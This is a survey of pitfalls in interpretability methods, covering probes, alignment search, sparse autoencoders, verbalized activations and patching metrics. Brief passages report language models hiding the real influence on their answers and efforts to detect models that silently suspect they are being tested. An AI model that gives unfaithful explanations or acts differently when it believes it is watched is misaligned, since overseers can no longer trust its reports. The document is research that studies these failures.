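Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT's word prediction depends on six linguistic properties by removing information about each from its activations. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. A probe could detect the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing detailed part of speech lowered accuracy by 82 points, 44 more than random removal, so BERT's word prediction does seem to depend on it. Removing dependency information lowered accuracy by 87 points, but it also deleted 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions. Deleting any 738 lowers accuracy nearly as much, so only about 5 of those points are specific to dependency. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.87), although six properties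 are too few to establish much about probes in general.

The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. It could in these tests, but in its original training the word was hidden. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have already used the information and no longer need it. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so it relies on the assumption that this is everything the network represents about the concept, which Lin and Liu call intervention completeness.

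*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that a decodable direction can mislead even when intervening on it has an effect. In the study, language models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The study examines whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses information about which option the expert named.

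In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced between 61% and 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent use of the cue therefore came from something the fitting procedure finds regardless of the labels.

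Eftekharizadeh applies the logic of selectivity to an intervention, counting its effect as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of the scrambled direction. The conclusion is that use of the cue is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the model doesn't use it, since another direction or a non-linear encoding could carry the influence. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by unequal amounts.

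### Fitting the intervention

Distributed alignment search seems to avoid mistaking information that can be decoded for information the model uses, because it accepts a direction only if changing it changes the output in the predicted way. Researchers begin with a hypothesised algorithm that has an intermediate variable. In the IOI task, the variable might record whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and the algorithm would answer B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The search then works on pairs of sentences, a base and a source.

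1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source. The result is the target answer.
2. Run the network on both sentences and save their activations at one layer.
3. Apply an alignment map φ, which re-expresses each activation in new coordinates without losing information, and copy a chosen set of coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Undo the map and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
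5. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that this answer matches the target more often.

The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs. In the standard version, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the map is a rotation. The researcher rotates both activations, swaps the chosen part and rotates back. When the chosen part is a single coordinate, this is the subspace patch that Makelov and colleagues examined. But the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not require a rotation, and some features may not lie along straight directions.

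In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map φ can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm and any network, some φ matches the two perfectly.

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
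- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own share.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Because every sentence has its own activation, a flexible φ can identify the source sentence and write its order, ABAB or ABBA, into the coordinates that the researcher will swap. It can store the identity of the base sentence in the other coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map only has to turn each combination of order and identity into some activation from which the network produces the target answer. This can work even if the network never computed the order of the names.

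The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They trained reversible neural networks as maps for small test networks and for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On a task that asks whether two equality comparisons agree, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs. On IOI, flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size, even though the theorem does not cover these models. They do not solve the task, which violates the fifth assumption.

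In practice the maps did not match every algorithm. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps having too little capacity. The learned map that scored perfectly on IOI also failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Ravichander and colleagues applied the same kind of test to verbs. The failure suggests that the flexible map had memorised names, much as a large probe memorises words.

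### Whether a simpler map is enough

The obvious response is to restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps, which cannot encode a lookup table. Evidence from the Pythia models supports this. As the 410-million-parameter model learned IOI, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map was nearly 100% accurate from the start. Results from linear maps are therefore informative, because they could have come out differently.

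Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The assumption may therefore do little harm for language models. But a linear search would miss any non-linear representations, so its success is poor evidence that none exist. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

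Linearity doesn't fully remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) fitted an alignment to a rule in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could control whether a Pythia model used a singular or plural verb by swapping the subject's gender.

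A constructed example shows how a linear map can do this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and doesn't affect the verb. The second makes the verb plural when it is above 0, and is −2 for every singular subject. Swapping "woman" into a sentence about a man changes the first coordinate by 2. As with the dormant pathways, a patch along an even mixture of the two coordinates passes on half of that change, which is the most a rotation can achieve. The second coordinate moves only to −1, so the verb stays singular. A general linear map can read the difference from the first coordinate and write it into the second at any scale. If it triples the difference, the second coordinate moves by 6, to 4, and the verb becomes plural. The map has connected the subject's gender to the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb. Sutter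 and colleagues prove that such "parasite features" exist for linear maps whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

The gender rule is implausible, but a researcher might well propose the second case, a carry variable in addition. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark had suggested that it might use a carry variable to do so. Rotations had failed to find one, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. With that map, swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, would change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

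Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. They note that backup components might have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't rely on those dimensions. They also used the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with their having found the model's own carrying step. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the output.

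### The fitted model or the conclusion

Replacing a learned alignment or probe with a simpler one overturns some claims but not others. If a researcher replaces the flexible map with a linear one and keeps the random Pythia model, the data and the claim, the near-perfect alignment disappears, so the flexible map was the source of the error. The carry variable is a similar case, since a rotation on the same model finds no alignment. A large MLP probe that memorises tags is also a source of error, though replacing it may not overturn the claim. A linear probe read parts of speech from ELMo just as easily, so the MLP probe gave weak support for a claim that was apparently true.

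The "encoded but unused" problem is different because better probes don't fix it. In the artificial string task, Ravichander and colleagues tried probes with one and two hidden layers and between 10 and 1,000 units, and every one detected the irrelevant letter. The probes were correct, since the network does hold the information. The mistake is inferring that the network uses it, so human inference is the better label for the source of the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this inference similarly, using decodability reported as computation as its example of a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

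A researcher who reports only that a probe can predict where phrases start from BERT's activations, with 85% accuracy, has made no mistake and needs no further experiment. An experiment becomes necessary when the researcher claims that BERT relies on this information, because probe accuracy alone can't show this. Elazar and colleagues needed a new experiment to test such a claim, so one could also attribute the mistaken inference to a missing intervention.

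## Sparse dictionaries and simplified models that differ from the network

Some interpretability methods replace part of a network with something easier to read, such as activations with fewer dimensions, a list of sparse features or a description in English. Researchers then study the replacement and present the results as findings about the network. This is reasonable if the replacement matches the network in the respects the findings concern. But researchers often check the match with a single score, on inputs much like those they used to build the replacement.

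### Simplified models on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to match brackets. Each sequence mixed 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. After training on 200,000 sequences, the models were almost perfect on new arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On more deeply nested sequences, they were right about 75% of the time.

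The second of the models' two layers does the matching through attention. It compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key, and attends most to the best match. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three separate ways. They used singular value decomposition to project the keys and queries onto the few directions that captured most of their variation across 1,000 training sequences. They also grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The third simplification, which requires no data, left the vectors unchanged and gave all the attention to the best match.

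With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, the original still succeeded but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. A researcher who relied on the four-dimensional model would expect the network to generalise worse than it did. Another simplified version, which gave all the attention to the best match, agreed with the original except on deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. It made the network look better at generalising than it was.

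The reduced vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lose finer distinctions. When the original model got a shallow bracket wrong, it usually attended to one that was two levels too high or too low, and the eight-dimensional version made the same kind of mistake. But at depths 11 and 12, the original often succeeded where the eight-dimensional version failed. The simplified model could explain some of the network's errors at familiar depths but not its behaviour at greater depths.

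Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to copy a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that appears to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages, even though the comparison included only characters that the original predicted correctly. There was no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in the training data.

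Part of the problem may be the data, since a simplification fitted to a wider range of inputs might capture more. But singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a direction with little variance can still matter. Suppose one feature has a variance of 9 and another, perpendicular to it, has a variance of 0.1. Keeping only the first preserves 98.9% of the total variance but deletes the second, even if the second determines the answer on some new input. The experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger divergences.

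### What the dictionary objective rewards

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder, in simplified form ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations h and penalises active entries in z. Researchers hope that the directions that minimise this quantity are the ones the network uses, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering the true features as a separate outcome from reconstructing activations. For a real language model, nobody has a list of true features to check against.

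The sparsity penalty can produce a dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly and still misrepresents the network. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" along a direction a and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction b, both of length one. The activation is a on most words that begin with S, and a + b on "short". On "short", a single entry for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than separate entries for a and b. Training therefore favours a dictionary with entries for a and (a + b)/√2 over one with entries for a and b, although both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

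This is called absorption, because the entry for "short" has absorbed part of the feature "begins with S". The activation for "short" still contains a at full strength, but a researcher who sees an entry that is active on almost every word beginning with S and silent on "short" might conclude that the network loses track of the first letter there. More data would not help, because a already appears without b on every other S-word.

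Splitting arises in a similar way. Suppose a concept has direction a, and each of its variants adds 0.3 along a direction of its own. Representing a variant with a general entry plus a small specific one incurs a sparsity penalty of 1.3λ, whereas a single entry for that variant incurs about 1.04λ. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a separate entry for each variant, without a general one. The number of entries for a concept depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so counting them reveals little about how many features the network has.

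Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions would underestimate how strong features are. For a single feature of strength s, estimated as z with a sparsity penalty of weight λ, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. Any feature weaker than λ/2 is estimated as zero. Newer designs reduce this problem, for example by deciding which entries are active separately from estimating their strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, researchers can't treat an inactive entry as evidence that the information is absent.

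The error, e = h − (b + Dz), is the part of the activation h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. When someone edits a feature by changing z to z′ and putting b + Dz′ back into the network, they also delete e, which distorts the measured effect of the edit. Suppose the network's score for the right answer is 10, drops to 7 when the unedited reconstruction replaces the activation, and drops to 6 with the edited one. The edit seems to lower the score by 4, but 3 of that comes from deleting the error. Using h + D(z′ − z) instead keeps e and changes only what the researcher meant to change, although Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the resulting activation may still lie outside the network's normal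 range.

### Circuits traced through a replacement

Some researchers replace whole components of a network, not just single activations. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a component's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder extends this across many layers. Researchers can then trace a computation through readable features and draw an attribution graph of which features contributed to which.

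*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

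The graph on its own describes the transcoder. Researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every input tested. For instance, a component that returns x and one that returns x² give the same outputs for 0 and 1. The results on brackets and code suggest that such hidden differences do appear when researchers try new kinds of input.

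The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence than the graph because the researchers observed the original model's answer. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, its predictions about edits would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available, but they note that it reduces the problem without removing it, because the features still belong to the transcoder. The successful swap supports the claim that some state at that point carries "Texas" and influences the answer. Every other connection in the graph would need its own test, and each prompt requires considerable human work.

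Some circuit methods show how much they leave out. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe circuits that are built from sparse features and include the reconstruction error as a separate node. If much of the effect on the answer passes through that node, the named features are only part of the explanation.

### Testing with random parts

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the overall scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several of the settings tested. The scores therefore don't necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure that is present without training.

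The text itself may supply much of that structure. A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector and carries that vector forward in the residual stream, so its activations on "Monday" will tend to resemble one another. A dictionary can find a direction for them, and the label "the word Monday" will be accurate, but the entry is not evidence that the network has learned anything about days of the week.

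Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first tested whether ordinary dictionaries could recover known features from artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries.

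When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For one of these designs, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so they were recoverable from the data.

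In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds very little to the average reconstruction error, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. This matters for safety research because a behaviour such as deception may be rare in the training text.

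TopK's success also depended on knowing how many features are active at once, which nobody knows for a real network. In another synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 entries and 23.4% when it kept 50. The synthetic features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment also occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text. But on a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the other designs recovered features poorly while explaining 77% to 84% of the variance at the same sparsity.

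On real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with three partly random kinds, all with 73,728 entries. The first had fixed random directions, so training could adjust only the encoder, which decides when each entry is active. The second could learn its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder and learned its directions.

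Each dictionary was scored on how much variance it explained and on how well a probe could predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment or topic, from one or five of its entries. The editing score measured whether changing entries could alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about that subject. The table gives BatchTopK's average scores over three training runs.

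| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on one entry | Probe on five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability by scoring model-written labels, much as Paulo and colleagues had. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and the best partly random ones 0.87. In the headline comparison, partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for fully trained ones. But the partly random scores come from different dictionaries, and no single one matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored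 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing. Those with directions kept near their starting points matched full training on editing but did worse on probing.

### How much the random baselines show

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the standard scores can't certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They called this a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their statistical tests support a cautious reading, because the partly random dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones more often than they matched them. Across the models, layers and designs in their repeated runs, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one entry and 20 of 30 for editing.

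Some of the baselines are also less random than they sound. A dictionary entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is a direction of length one perpendicular to r. Training can change v freely, so the entry can reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to r. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that such an entry has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but it could still be a useful partial match.

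They also tested stricter limits. Requiring a similarity of 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap from 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered explained variance to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. The extra freedom therefore explains part of the baseline's performance, but probably not most of it.

A related objection applies to the interpretability score. A label describes when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines had trained encoders, so their entries could have been active in meaningful patterns even if their output directions remained close to random. The baseline with a random encoder is the harder test for labels, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7. Even this result could reflect the labelling process or the text more than the dictionary, since a language model can often find a theme in any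 group of similar passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found themes in passages grouped by random directions in BERT.

A large dictionary can also inflate the probing score. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance, and the test selects the best ones. On some tasks, all the dictionaries scored about the same. In layer 19 of the same model, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.512 on editing, and the partly random ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. Scores this close may reflect the limits of the test as much as similarity between the dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately.

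Korznikov and colleagues' control checks only what the dictionary has learned, so a dictionary could beat its randomised versions by describing the text well and still give similar results on an untrained network.

Dictionaries can be useful even if their entries are not the network's own features. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider them suitable for exploration, when researchers don't yet know which concept to look for and so can't train a probe. Dictionaries can also have practical uses. One project removed language-related entries from text embeddings so that a search engine could match documents by meaning across languages, and its success doesn't depend on how the original model used those entries. Informal notes in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

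When researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler methods often compete well with sparse dictionaries. In a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, adding the average difference between activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using dictionary entries scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. They also report that one apparent advantage of dictionary-based probes shrank when researchers compared them with better probes on the original activations.

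### Activations put into English

Dictionary entries need labels, and the labels are often the weakest part of the method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the list of entries with text. It uses two adapted copies of the target model. A *verbalizer* describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and a *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations.

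Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method's reconstruction objective does not require descriptions to be readable or to have any meaningful connection to the activation. When they started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. A penalty also kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

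The descriptions have nevertheless led to real findings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. In another test, the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

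Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from a description can show that the description identifies the activation, but not that it explains it. They imagine a description containing two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the second with a false claim about the model's purpose would change the score only to the extent that it moved the reconstructed vector, so a false claim that left the vector in the same place would score as well as a true one.

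Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Removing true claims increased it most, removing false but related claims increased it less, and removing unrelated false claims increased it least, though the trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score measures how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims do better because they are usually closer. The test covered only claims about the input text, which a reader can check, and none about the model's reasoning.

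In the mouse rhyme, changing the words in the description changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words matter, but reply that "mouse" selects a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what the state does by steering the model and observing its rhyme, not from the reconstruction score. The distinction seems right, although the descriptions remain an easy way to decide which interventions to try.

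An independent experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the scoring problem directly by training two of these systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from false statements about the text that Claude was asked to write.

| Starting descriptions | Explained variance after the warm start | Explained variance after full training | Claims judged plausible after full training |
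|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The system that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary system, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Training on reconstruction also lowered the ordinary system's share of plausible claims, which was 21% at the start. Another Claude model judged claims plausible if they were true of the input text, which is an easier standard than being true of the studied model's computation.

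The false descriptions were still partly accurate, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. This may have been enough, since a system whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text reached an explained variance of 0.67. The experiment therefore fits Šekrst and Geld's account well, because a description with a little accurate identifying information can reach a high explained variance even when much of its detail is invented. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than these small ones, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible, despite a lower explained variance of 0.61.

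Training removes some errors. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation is more dangerous because it can help reconstruction and so survive training.

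Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking conclusions by other means. Anthropic particularly wants to use the method to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, which is hard to check. The researchers found that the descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluation prompts than on real conversations, and less often when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way without being a belief about being tested. They suggest editing a claim in the description, steering the model with the resulting difference and comparing its behaviour with the prediction. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would also need a case in which a model that believes it is being tested behaves differently from one that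 only registers unusual formatting.

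## Metrics that reward the wrong explanation

Judged by explained variance alone, an autoencoder system that began from false descriptions looked almost as good as one that began from ordinary summaries. A metric misleads when its score is high for a reason unrelated to the claim, or when another reasonable metric would reverse the conclusion on the same network, data and method. Researchers have found both problems in the scores used for patching, circuits, feature labels and automated researchers.

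### Logits and probabilities

A patching experiment can measure the change in the logit difference or in the right answer's probability. A token's probability is e raised to its logit (its raw score), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. In the constructed cases below, the model chooses between "Mary" (the right answer), "John" and "the".

| Effect of the patch | Logits before (Mary, John, the) | Logits after | Logit difference, Mary − John | Probability of Mary |
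|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers Mary by 2 | 0, 5, 0 | −2, 5, 0 | −5 → −7 | 0.7% → 0.1% |
| Lowers Mary by 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 → −2 | 46.8% → 10.7% |
| Raises both names by 2 | 2, 0, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 2 → 2 | 25.9% → 66.5% |

The patch changes the logit for "Mary" by the same amount in the first two rows, but in the first row its probability is already so low that it barely changes. In the last row, the probability more than doubles while the logit difference stays the same.

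*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that the choice of metric can affect which attention heads are detected in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted indirect object identification (IOI) sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". They then restored the original activation of one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Wang and colleagues had already identified two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected both when they measured the effect by logit difference, but missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11, when they measured it by probability.

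After the corruption, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Detection required an effect of about −0.027, and the head's effect of −0.022 was too small. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detectable by this measure.

The choice of metric can affect where a fact seems to be stored. Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, for example the last token of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers in groups of five and calculated the ratio of the total effect at that token to the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. When they replaced the subject with a related one, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with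 random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token appeared to matter more than the middle tokens by probability but less by logit difference.

Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. On factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as substituting a different subject did. On IOI sentences, noise made head 10 in layer 0 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal range. The name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on ordinary prompts, but under noise they gave 0.26 and 0.21 to the two names. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory, and substitution gave the sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks. Different substitutions also trace different information. Changing only the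 second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

The direction of patching can also change which components look important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component C that works only if both A and B do. If a researcher restores A alone in a corrupted run, B is still corrupted and the behaviour doesn't recover, so A looks irrelevant. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so A looks essential. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone has no effect.

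Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, together with substituted tokens where possible. One reason they gave was the case in the table's last row, where a head raises every name's logit equally. Such a head may be important, but it does not help the model choose between names. This is a good argument when studying how the model picks the right name, but a poor one when studying how it comes to produce a name at all.

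Later researchers have largely followed the advice. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues adopted the logit difference based on Zhang and Nanda's evidence, while noting that no metric is perfect. In the dispute over subspace patching, Makelov and colleagues likewise preferred the logit difference to counting flipped answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities because they give complementary information. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several metrics, at least one of them roughly linear in the logits.

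### Scoring a circuit

As Nainani and colleagues did, researchers score a circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it and comparing its logit difference with the full model's. Mueller and colleagues' version of this faithfulness score also subtracts a baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the full model's logit difference, m(C) is the circuit's, and m(∅) is the logit difference after replacing every component. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model.

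Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit while varying three choices: whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them, whether to use average activations or activations from another prompt, and whether to make the replacements at every token or only at those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with connections replaced at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

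The order of averaging also changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure on the real data as well. Miller and colleagues also found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts, so the 87% average hides large differences between prompts. Scores were also consistently higher for one of the two word orders.

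Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement partly defines the task. Setting a component to zero deletes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information and deletes only what varies, such as which name is right. On this view, many of the conflicting scores are correct but measure different things, so it is a mistake to report one as a property of the circuit alone.

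It can also be unclear whether a circuit should perform well or behave like the model. Mueller and colleagues measure these separately. They compute faithfulness at many circuit sizes, then use the area under the resulting curve to measure performance and the area between the curve and 1 to measure resemblance. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of about 1.3 at nearly every size and another's have about 0.9. The first method scores better on performance (1.3 against 0.9) but worse on resemblance (0.3 against 0.1), where lower is better. Its circuits probably omit components that work against the right answer, even though those components are part of how the model behaves.

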